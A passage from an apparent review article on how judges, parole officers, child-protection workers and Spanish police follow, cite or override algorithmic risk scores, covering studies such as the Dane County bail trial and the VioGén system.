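Evidence from parole in Georgia seems to show the opposite. Officers there supervise people after prison, and a risk score from 1 to 10 determines the recommended level of supervision. The recommended level is standard for scores of 1 to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialized for 9 or 10. Officers can choose a different level.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people with scores next to a cut-off. Officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941.

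| Officer's decision | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 55% |
| Chose lighter supervision | 63% |

Stricter overrides were associated with reoffending rates 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, depending on which background factors were adjusted for. Lighter overrides showed no clear difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers' judgment adds something the algorithm misses.

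That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Assamidanov and Powell describe the assignment of officers as random, but officers still chose which people to override the tool for, and the main analysis compares those people with the rest. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers pick riskier people for strict supervision, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. But the recorded differences are mixed. The people whom officers moved to stricter supervision had more arrests for violence than those for whom officers followed the tool, but they were also about a year older and had fewer felony and drug arrests, which would usually suggest less reoffending.

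Even if stricter supervision did cause the drop, officers did not necessarily choose better than the algorithm. Close supervision might have helped just as much if the tool had assigned it to the same number of other people. A fair test would hold the amount of strict supervision fixed, as Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, and compare how much crime the officers' choices prevented with how much the tool's would have.

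### Whether judges were pursuing other aims

The most serious objection to the bail study is that it may count deliberate leniency, like that of Virginia's judges toward young defendants, as a prediction mistake.

Angelova and colleagues checked several versions of this objection. Judges might care more about violent crime than missed court dates, so the researchers repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and found similar results. They also weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. More than 90% of the judges they had identified as weak remained so.

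Judges might also be more lenient toward certain groups. If a judge deliberately released riskier young people, the apparent mistake would disappear when that judge was compared with the algorithm among young defendants only. The researchers compared judges with the algorithm separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

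The checks can't account for reasons that the data don't record. A judge might release a single mother despite a fairly high risk because jail would harm her children. The city's law does not allow that reason, but the prediction could still be accurate. Unlike this judge, the measure treats all detentions as equally harmful. Judges may also have less admirable aims, such as protecting their jobs, which could explain the stricter decisions before elections that Angelova and colleagues found in their other study.

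*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) makes fewer assumptions about what judges want. It tests whether any trade-off between jailing people needlessly and releasing people who then commit misconduct could justify a judge's decisions. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race and age group, 40% of the people a judge released from one risk band missed court, while at most 10% of those the judge jailed from another band would have. A judge who minded missed court dates enough to jail the second group should not have released the first, so no consistent trade-off explains both choices, even if the judge had extra information about each person's risk.

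By this test, at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic prediction mistakes. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports a share of 20% to 32% among the 25 busiest judges between 2008 and 2013, depending on whether the test allowed judges' preferences to vary with a defendant's race, age or charge. The judges who made these mistakes treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Their largest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and mostly involved Black defendants. The test found no mistakes in the middle of the range.

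The 20% in New York does not contradict the 90% in the mid-Atlantic city. The 20% is the minimum share of judges whose choices no allowed set of aims could justify, while the 90% is the share who did worse than an algorithm at the aim set by law. A judge could easily do worse than the algorithm at that aim and still make choices that some allowed set of aims would justify. The New York test also assumes that judges' preferences depend only on the characteristics the researchers specify. If a judge is more reluctant to jail married people, for example, and the data don't record marriage, a deliberate choice could look like a mistake.

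These checks make it unlikely that differences in how judges value types of misconduct or broad groups of defendants explain the main result. Some of the gap could still come from judges' unrecorded mercy or self-interest, so the 2.4 points are better read as the extra misconduct from judges' discretion as a whole than from prediction mistakes alone.

In Courthouse News, data scientist Cathy O'Neil objects more broadly that deciding whom to jail is a philosophical and political question on which people disagree. Her objection applies less to a city whose law sets one aim, but even there the law doesn't specify how much misconduct must be prevented to justify jailing one more person.

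### Why poor overrides do not settle the case for automation

If most judges make an algorithm's advice worse, letting the algorithm decide could reduce misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues say it could well have done so in the mid-Atlantic city. But their comparison gives the algorithm each judge's own release rate, which ranged from just above 70% to over 95%, so it does not describe an actual policy. An automated court would need one cut-off for everybody. Choosing it means deciding how many people to jail, which cannot be settled by prediction.

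Automation would also remove the overrides that helped. The better judges show that a person and an algorithm together can do better than the algorithm alone. Letting only those judges override the tool would keep that benefit, but the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to reliably identify the better ones. Skill seems to vary in other fields too. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires. They also cite research in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

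Judges with poor records overall may still make some good overrides, especially when the tool malfunctions. Fogliato and De-Arteaga used a software glitch at a child-maltreatment hotline to test whether staff overrode the tool more often when it displayed the wrong score. According to an earlier version of the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, previous research on such a hotline had found that they did. Judges whose tool rarely malfunctions would have few chances to catch such errors, so a study of their decisions would reflect little of this ability, even though it would still matter when the tool failed.

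The result also depends on the tool. The mid-Atlantic city tested its algorithm on local defendants and updated it several times. Its scores predicted misconduct nearly as well as a much more complex model. Other courts can't assume their tools are as good. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a different tool did worse than the judge.

An algorithm can correct judges' mistakes without replacing them in every case. Rambachan and Ludwig simulated using a statistical rule in place of the New York judges who made systematic mistakes. The rule improved on those judges' decisions under most assumptions about how harmful needless detention is, but for a range of intermediate assumptions it did no better or did worse. Rambachan found that using the algorithm only where judges make systematic mistakes was better than leaving every decision to them. In New York, that would mean relying on the algorithm for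 people with the lowest and highest predicted risk and leaving the cases in between to judges.

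## The randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city always had the tool's advice, so nobody could see how they would have decided without it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers could compare decisions made with and without a tool's advice. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment in about half of bail hearings, chosen essentially at random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. Decades earlier, researchers had tested simpler bail guidelines in Manhattan and Philadelphia.

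### How the trial worked

At a Dane County bail hearing, the judge mainly chooses between a *signature bond*, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, and *cash bail*, the county's term for money bail. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that these hearings usually lasted three to seven minutes, with a prosecutor and a defense lawyer present. The judge always had the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and could look up the defendant's record on a computer.

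The case number determined whether the judge also had the tool's printout. If the number was even, staff gave copies to him and both lawyers, and if it was odd, the software blocked printing. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose a case's group.

The printout showed the two six-point scores, the violence flag, the record they were based on and a recommendation. Seven of the tool's nine factors are used to calculate the new-arrest score, as in the Montana example. The other two are whether the current charge is violent and whether the person missed court more than two years ago.

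A local grid, the Decision Making Framework, combined the scores with county policies to produce one of four recommendations, from a signature bond to cash bail with maximum conditions. The researchers simplified these to "signature bond" or "cash bail".

The two main academic papers cover 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, 948 with the printout and 943 without. They include only each person's first arrest in the study, which makes it less likely that the judge remembered a score from an earlier hearing. One court commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the trial's cases, so the trial was close to an experiment on a single judge.

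### Agreement without the advice

Staff calculated a recommendation in every case, even when the judge never saw it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) could therefore count how often the judge agreed with the tool without seeing its recommendation.

| | Judge had no printout | Judge had the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
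| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool advised cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool advised a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its advice. The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 10 points. The agreement rate in the right-hand column therefore does not mean that the tool determined three-quarters of his decisions.

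Even the 70% agreement rate overstates how similarly the judge and the tool assessed defendants. Without the printout, the judge chose signature bonds in 75% of cases, and the tool would have advised them in 64%. Even unrelated decisions made at those rates would match 57% of the time, because most decisions in both sets would be signature bonds.

These figures also give a rough estimate of reliance as Guo and colleagues define it. Without the printout, the judge and the tool disagreed in 30.1 of every 100 cases. If the printout never moved the judge away from the tool's advice, it changed his decision in 5.6 of those 30.1 cases, a reliance of about 19%, which is close to the 22% estimated for Kentucky.

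The true influence may have been somewhat larger. Hanson told the researchers that he got better at guessing what the tool would have shown in cases without a printout as he got to know it. If he acted on those guesses, the tool also affected decisions in the comparison group. The trial therefore measures the effect of giving a printout to a judge who already knows the tool, which may be smaller than the effect of introducing the tool in a new court.

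### Changes that cancel out

Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. He issued 705 signature bonds in each group. But Greiner and colleagues broke down all 2,262 hearings from the first year by the tool's new-arrest score and found changes in opposite directions that largely cancel out in the average.

| New-arrest score | Signature bonds without the printout | Signature bonds with the printout | Difference |
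|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 88.5% | +4.0 points |
| 2 | 86.2% | 92.0% | +5.8 points |
| 3 | 79.3% | 87.0% | +7.7 points |
| 4 | 71.9% | 64.7% | −7.2 points |
| 5 | 55.8% | 45.5% | −10.3 points |
| 6 | 41.3% | 25.0% | −16.3 points |

The printout made the judge more lenient toward people with low scores and stricter toward people with high ones, as its designers intended. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, analyzed all 30 months and found the same pattern. Among people with a score of 5, for example, 45% received signature bonds when the judge had the printout, compared with 58% when the judge did not.

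Unlike Albright's Kentucky study, the trial cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the scores, because both were on the same printout. Hanson said he paid more attention to the scores and the record of missed court dates than to the recommendation, which he suspected reflected a debate about community standards more than evidence.

Imai and colleagues also found signs that the printout made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward high-risk men. The share of women who got signature bonds rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Only about 400 of the defendants were women, so the wider gap could easily be due to chance. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

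The variance of bail amounts was about half as large with the printout. Greiner and colleagues take this as evidence that the tool made decisions more uniform. But bail ranged up to $1 million, and a few very large amounts can account for most of the variance, so the evidence is weaker than it appears from the statistical test.

### Errors with and without the advice

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of wrong decision. A *false positive* is requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed misconduct on a signature bond. A *false negative* is giving a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct. Because of the selection problem, the court's records show the false negatives but not the false positives.

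Randomization gets around this when the aim is to measure a change in errors. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is a visible success, or cash bail, which is a hidden error. If the visible successes rise by some amount, the hidden errors must fall by the same amount:

change in false positives = −(change in people who got signature bonds and behaved well)

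Suppose 60 out of every 100 defendants would behave well. If the judge gives signature bonds to 50 of those 60 without the printout and 53 with it, false positives fall from 10 to 7. The drop would be 3 whatever the total, so researchers don't need to know how many defendants would behave well.

Imai and colleagues published the counts needed for a simple version of this calculation. The table shows how the number of errors per 100 cases changed with the printout.

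| Type of misconduct | False negatives | False positives | All errors | Plausible range for all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −6.6 to +8.1 |
| New arrest | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −9.0 to +5.5 |
| New violent arrest | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 | −3.0 to +7.0 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated data and adjusted for defendants' characteristics, which should make the estimates more precise. They also found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or total errors. The judge also did not clearly become better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

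The ranges in the table include a useful improvement, but the small shift in decisions sets a tighter limit on any improvement. If the printout moved the judge only toward the advice, it changed about 5.6 decisions per 100, so it could have removed at most about 5.6 errors per 100.

The method also assumes that the printout affects defendants' behavior only through the judge's choice of bond. The report by Greiner and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. Judges usually did not set a level of supervision. In those cases, staff used the tool's recommended level for supervised defendants in the printout group and their own judgment for those in the other group. If supervision changes behavior, the two groups could have different misconduct rates even with identical bail decisions. Neither paper measures how much this matters.

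Hanson thought the tool improved his decisions and called it "the best tool I have". When a researcher asked how he would react if it turned out to have no effect on misconduct or jail time, he said he would be astonished. His reaction is another reason to doubt the Loomis trial judge's statement that the score had made no difference.

### Why misconduct did not fall

The full trial found no effect on misconduct, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Defendants were arrested again in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations.

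The tool was bad at sorting people by risk in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. The problem may be partly local. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research* describes a study of Pierce County in which the probability of missing court rose by 22% with each extra point, and the probability of a new arrest by 31%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including this one, that reported scores of 64% to 73% on the measure on which Virginia's tool scored 57.9%.

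The other explanation is that cash bail does little to prevent misconduct. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would commit misconduct on a signature bond but not with cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented very little misconduct, although they could still have spared people needless bail. The count of errors is also harder to interpret, because cash bail counts as correct for anyone who would commit misconduct on a signature bond, even if it prevents nothing.

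### The tool acting alone

The trial had no group in which the tool made the decisions, which makes the tool's errors harder to measure. But when the judge and the tool agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements matter when comparing them.

Among the 943 cases without a printout, the tool would have recommended cash bail for 195 people to whom the judge gave signature bonds. The records show how these people behaved. The judge required cash bail from 89 people for whom the tool would have recommended signature bonds, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on signature bonds. Suppose 146 of the 195 stayed out of trouble. Even if all 89 would also have stayed out of trouble, the tool would have produced at least 57 more false positives than the judge, or about 6 per 100 cases.

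Using a more refined version of this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, whether or not the judge saw the printout. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%. The difference was especially large for nonwhite defendants. False negatives did not clearly differ, so the tool's extra strictness had no clear benefit.

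Which system is better also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who then misses court. For new violent arrests, the judge was clearly better if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who is then arrested for a violent crime. Below those ratios, the data did not show clearly which was better. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

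Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide whether to require cash bail. It too imposed more needless cash bail than the judge. This result provides little evidence about current models, which are far more capable, although any model given the same inputs would be limited by how few facts they include about each defendant.

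The assistive label fits Dane County in one respect, since the judge with the tool made fewer needless bail decisions than the tool would have made alone. But he did about as well without the tool, so the advantage over automation came from his own judgment.

### Why most judges did worse than the algorithm elsewhere

In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, which seems to contradict the result from Dane County. Much of the difference may come from how the studies set up the comparison. The mid-Atlantic study gave the algorithm each judge's own release rate, so it tested only who was better at ranking defendants by risk. In Dane County, the tool used the county's cut-off, which was stricter than the judge's. Some of the needless cash bail it recommended therefore reflects the policy in the local grid, not bad predictions.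 With a more lenient grid, the same scores might have matched or beaten the judge, but the trial papers don't test this.

The studies also used different measures and methods. The mid-Atlantic study measured misconduct among the people judges released, while the Dane County study also counted needless cash bail as an error. Angelova and colleagues had to infer what jailed defendants would have done from differences between judges, while the Dane County researchers relied on randomization and reported a range where the data were incomplete.

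The tools and hearings also differed. Dane County used a national tool that had not been tested on local defendants and seems to have worked poorly there. Its judge also heard from lawyers on both sides, which was rare in the mid-Atlantic city. Their information may have helped him see things the tool missed.

The judge who dominated the trial may also just have been unusually good, and the trial cannot show whether he is typical. Its confidence intervals allow for chance in which cases received a printout, but not for how differently another judge might have used it. Solving this problem would require more judges, because more cases from the same courtroom would not show how others use the printout. The researchers have begun similar trials in other places, which could help.

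Dane County decided to end the randomization before the results were in. According to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), staff were to start printing the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody on January 3, 2020, four years before the final report came out.

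## Interviews and case reports: why officials ignore, cite or accept scores

The Dane County trial measured how a printout changed decisions in one courtroom, mostly those of one judge. Interviews can show why other officials follow some scores and not others, although the answers depend on how well people understand and report their own decisions. The officials described range from Pennsylvania judges who barely knew their tool existed to Spanish police who reportedly leave about 95% of scores unchanged.

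### Bail judges who cite scores selectively

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West of the United States. The video interviews took place between July 2022 and July 2023 and averaged 52 minutes. They were semi-structured, meaning the questions were planned but the judges could take the conversation elsewhere. The judges interviewed were 44% of those who heard pretrial cases in these courts, a high share given how seldom judges agree to take part in research. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court and interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders.

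Judges described deciding case by case whether a score deserved attention. Esthappan traces these choices to three pressures: caseload, the law and public scrutiny.

Hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often about five. One judge said he normally looked for the reasons behind a high score to see if he agreed with it. When he had just rushed into court and had no time to read the file, he went straight to the number, so he relied on the score most when he was least able to check it. Another judge doubted some of the information behind the scores because defendants had supplied it themselves, but still found very high and very low scores useful.

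Under the law, judges are supposed to protect the public using the least restrictive conditions that will do so. Judges often set a score aside when they thought following it would strike the wrong balance between these aims. One dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. The same judge distrusted low scores when weapons were involved. In a hearing that Esthappan observed, a public defender was citing his client's low score when she interrupted him and ordered detention because the case involved a high-capacity magazine. The tool did not count weapons, so she may have been adding relevant information, or she may just have had strong feelings about guns. Interviews cannot show which kind of override improves predictions.

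Public scrutiny made judges afraid of releasing someone who would then hurt a person. Judges in the Southern court spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow. Detaining someone needlessly carried no similar risk. Many judges opened hearings by announcing that a statistically validated tool guided their decisions, and said "despite the risk score" when they departed from it. This fits the liability explanation for Kentucky's results, which is that advice shields judges from blame.

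Esthappan concludes that judges used scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, but some of the judges quoted used their discretion to be lenient. One said he sometimes cited a favorable score to justify release when a victim wanted the defendant locked up, and the judge in the crack case overrode her tool to be lenient. The interviews better support the broader claim that judges cite scores when they help defend a decision and discount them when they don't. Esthappan did not measure outcomes, so we don't know how often this led to harsher or milder treatment.

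A judge may make a decision and then cite a risk score to support it. The hearing record would show a decision that matches the score and a stated reason that mentions it, even though the judge did not defer to the score. Records of what judges cite are therefore poor evidence of what influenced them.

### Changes before the judge sees the score

Human discretion also affects the score itself. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in the pretrial process, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's pretrial tool, which is separate from its sentencing score, requires an officer to interview the defendant in jail and judge factors such as employment and history of drug abuse.

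Officers interpreted these factors differently. One counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week as employed, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Another officer said they changed the answers when a defendant was close to the cut-off to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the new answers if these seemed legitimate.

Virginia's officers can also formally override the recommendation before the report reaches the judge, although under state guidelines they should do so in no more than 15% of cases. Some recommended detention for people accused of rape or child sexual abuse, whatever the tool's advice, because they feared being blamed for a release. One explained, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me." If the judge trusts the officer's recommendation, each may be counting on the other to correct mistakes. A researcher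 who sees only the final recommendation could mistake the judge's agreement with an officer for agreement with the algorithm.

### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool

Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020, ten years after the legislature ordered one. The tool adds up points for factors such as age, gender and prior convictions, for a total between 0 and 18. Judges don't see the total. The sentencing form shows "Additional Information" for people with low or high scores and "NA" for everyone in between. "Additional Information" is a recommendation that the judge order a presentence report, a background investigation that might show the person is a good candidate for an alternative to prison.

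For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties, along with probation officers and current and former staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two judges said they consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember it ever affecting whether they ordered a report. Five judges called it "useless" or "worthless".

Earlier research often attributes such resistance to distrust of algorithms or fear of losing professional status. Pruss heard some of this from judges, one of whom said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most of the judges liked data, nearly all said they followed the sentencing guidelines, and a small majority supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process. Even those enthusiastic about other tools saw little value in this one. Pruss points to three organizational reasons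 instead.

One reason was that judges had settled habits about when to order presentence reports. Depending on the judge and county, they ordered the reports for every trial case, only for serious cases or almost never. In many counties, including the two largest, the reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. The tool was therefore meant to change a decision that judges did not want to change and that rarely affected the sentence.

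The tool had also lost most of its content before it reached the courts. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, nearly all critical and many about racial bias. It responded by removing the most controversial features, including the display of risk scores. Activists considered the weakened version a victory. Over half of the judges said they would have preferred different information, such as how sentences affect reoffending or how the tool calculated its result.

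The third reason was poor communication. The pandemic disrupted the planned training, and several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One judge phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they didn't believe their county had such a tool.

Pruss tried to recruit 86 judges, and only 17% took part. Those who agreed were probably more interested in risk assessment than most, which would make the lack of use more striking. The commission's own data also support the interviews, since judges ordered presentence reports about as often after the tool was introduced as before.

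Virginia's sentencing score also shows judges little, only a checked or unchecked box, but it changed some sentences. This is likely because the box recommends a type of punishment, which a judge can impose immediately, while Pennsylvania's label recommends ordering a further report, which can take 60 days or longer. One Pennsylvania judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". Ignoring the advice may have spared some low-risk defendants that wait. In Pennsylvania, human control limited the harm the tool could do, but mainly because judges ignored the tool.

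### What child protection workers said and did

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, looked for all three responses among 13 children's services practitioners in the United States and the United Kingdom. They worked at four sites with three tools that help staff decide which children may need attention. Snow classified nine as combining the tool's advice with their own judgment, five as ignoring it and one as deferring to it. Two people fitted more than one category.

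Practitioners counted as combining if they were willing to reconsider or change a decision because of the tool. They used it, for example, to set priorities, start conversations with families earlier or check their own conclusions. One said the tool reminded her to ask whether she was dismissing a case just because she had seen the family so many times. Those who ignored the tool said it had no effect on their decisions.

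Snow found five conditions that tended to separate the two groups. People who combined the advice with their own judgment usually:

- understood what data the tool used and what it predicted;
- accepted that human judgment has limits and biases;
- thought the tool helped them do their job better;
- had been able to suggest changes to it;
- found that it mostly matched their experience.

People who ignored the tool tended to report the opposite. One had visited a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. But these conditions may not have caused the difference, because someone who has already decided to ignore a tool has little reason to learn how it works or suggest improvements. The last condition is also a doubtful reason for trust, since a tool that only confirms what people already think cannot correct them.

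Snow also gave each practitioner three realistic cases to discuss, which drew out responses that direct questions had not. One practitioner said that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. But when a case described a child with five flags whom she had met and had no worries about, she said she would investigate immediately. Snow counted this as the study's one case of deference, though he noted that the practitioner may have been cautious rather than deferential. The evidence of deference would have been stronger if she had dropped an investigation against her own judgment after the tool showed a low risk, but nobody in the study did this.

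In another scenario, the tool rated a child as low risk, but staff had wrongly closed a nearly identical case the week before. Several practitioners said they would be more careful because of the earlier mistake. The weaker bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city reacted similarly, releasing fewer people after an unrelated defendant's violent arrest. Of the nine practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgment, seven showed some bias of this kind. Designers may recommend combining advice with judgment, but Snow had no data on whether it led to better decisions for children.

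The low count of reported deference is weak evidence that deference is rare. Two of the four sites had not yet begun using their tools in everyday work, so the answers there were hypothetical. Staff at another site had been told not to base decisions solely on the tool, so they knew which answer their employer wanted. People who defer without noticing would also not report it.

### Spanish police and the 95% figure

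Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate whether a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. When a woman reports an assault, an officer interviews her and then answers yes-or-no questions on topics such as weapons, threats and jealousy. The software weights the answers, adds them up and assigns one of five risk levels. The level determines her protection, which ranges from occasional check-ins to round-the-clock surveillance.

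Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the assigned level in 95% of cases, a figure it attributes to 2014 research by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also dates the figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave a similar figure to the New York Times for an investigation that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Their figure may come from a new count or from the old one.

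Eticas, a Spanish organization that audits algorithms, infers from this rate that police have handed their judgment over to the software. That inference is too strong, partly because the same audit says officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. Suppose that in 100 cases an officer would have chosen a higher level in 5 and a lower one in 15. The officer could change only the first 5, so the record would show 95% acceptance despite 20 disagreements.

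Agreement could also be high because officers and the software rely on much of the same information. In Dane County, the judge had only two options and matched the tool's advice about 70% of the time without seeing it. Spanish officers choose among five levels, so their 95% agreement probably reflects some deference, but the acceptance rate does not show how much.

Some deference to VioGén's scores might be justified. In a 2017 study by its developers, the software scored 66% to 80% on a measure where guessing would score 50%. Virginia's sentencing score reached 57.9% on the same measure. According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% to about 15% of cases since 2007, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of this is due to VioGén.

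The mistakes can be fatal. The New York Times found scores for 98 women whom partners or former partners later killed, and 55 of them had been at the two lowest risk levels. Those levels made up 83% of active cases in 2024. A rough comparison of the two shares suggests that women at higher levels were about four times as likely to be killed, so the score does have some predictive value. But a low level does not guarantee safety, and an officer's review would need to identify the women at those levels who are in more danger than their scores indicate.

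Judges decide on restraining orders, so they can act as a second check. According to The Star, a judge in Seville refused one to Stefany González Escarraman in 2016, citing her "negligible" VioGén level and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2018, a judge in Castellón refused to stop a father from seeing his two daughters, partly because police had rated the risk as low, and he later killed them both. According to AlgorithmWatch, the children's mother had recorded him saying, "We will all end up dead and me in jail". These cases show that a second human review can fail by treating the first review's result as independent evidence. They do not show how often judges rely on the score, because journalists chose them for ending in death.

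The human role also affects whether the law provides for an audit. A 2015 Spanish law provides for audits of automated decisions by public bodies, but Eticas notes that it covers only decisions made without human involvement. VioGén falls outside the law because an officer confirms or changes each score, even though officers confirm nearly all of them. Eticas asked to audit the system with the ministry's cooperation but never got access to the data.

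### What has changed since 2014

The 95% figure dates from 2014, before Spain changed the system. In March 2019, Spain added a second calculation for the risk of homicide, which can raise the overall level automatically. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the government announced VioGén 2, which requires police to enter more information and can no longer label a woman as facing no risk. In *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, Borraz (2026) reports that the Interior Ministry has been preparing a new protocol, based on an analysis of dozens of murders and attempted murders, for the next government to introduce.

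The workload has also grown, from about 52,000 active cases in Spain in 2015 to about 110,000 in 2026 (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas*). The acceptance rate could have risen or fallen since 2014, though better predictions and less time for each case would both make officers less likely to disagree.

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will be violent or reoffend. Staff reportedly disagree with its output in only a few percent of cases. This figure is weaker evidence than the one for VioGén because its date and method are unclear.

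### Working conditions and the cost of disagreeing

The table compares the conditions in three of these settings.

| | US bail judges | Pennsylvania sentencing judges | Spanish police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical response | Cite the score selectively | Ignore the tool | Keep about 95% of scores |
| Time | About five minutes per hearing | Following the advice can add 60 days or more | At least a couple of hours for the first report |
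| Other information | Arrest report and lawyers' arguments, often incomplete | The case itself and the defendant in person | Victim's account, police databases, sometimes witnesses |
| Departing from the advice | Judges often explain it aloud | Requires no action | Officers can raise the level but not lower it |
| Blame for a bad outcome | Falls on the judge who released someone | Hard to connect to the tool | Disputed between police, software and state |
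| Independence | High, though some face reelection | High | Officers follow a national protocol |

Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because Spanish officers spend far longer on a first report than American judges spend on a bail hearing. Police interviewed González Escarraman for about five hours. But officers can interview a victim at length without investigating independently. In another case that ended in murder, the victim was tired and wanted to go home, and her neighbors told reporters that the police had never spoken to them. An officer who knows only the questionnaire answers has little basis for disagreeing with the result.

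Judges can probably ignore advice more easily because they are independent, but officials in a hierarchy sometimes reject it too. Before the 2017 software change, US immigration officers overrode advice to release people well over half the time.

The effort or political risk of disagreeing with a score seems to explain more. In Pennsylvania, judges could ignore the tool without doing anything, while following it meant ordering a report and waiting. For bail judges, detaining someone despite a low score was politically safer than releasing someone despite a high one. In Spain, raising a woman's risk level commits police to more protection, and some officers are responsible for more than 100 victims. Officials in all three settings tended to choose the response that brought them the least work or political risk. This is only a plausible reading of a few settings that differ in many other ways,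 including what the tools predict and how good they are.

Accounts differ on whether VioGén shifts blame away from the police. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote an EU report on the system, told the New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences decisions, argued that the system gets credit for successes while people get blamed for failing to monitor it. Both can be true if officers feel protected when they accept a score but are blamed after a death. In 2020, González Escarraman's family won a verdict against the state for its failure to assess her risk properly and protect her.

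Changes within one agency are better evidence than comparisons between countries, because the tool and the staff stay largely the same. Eticas cites research from 2020 suggesting that Spanish officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. The pandemic also changed much else about police work and domestic violence, so the extra workload may not have been the only cause.

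## Controlled experiments on automation bias and selective adherence

Court records and interviews rarely show whether a judge followed a risk score because of trust in the computer, lack of time, or simple agreement. Experimenters can vary one of these factors at a time. For example, they can give all participants identical advice and change only its stated source. However, most participants aren't judges, and their answers don't affect real defendants.

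### Algorithms compared with human experts

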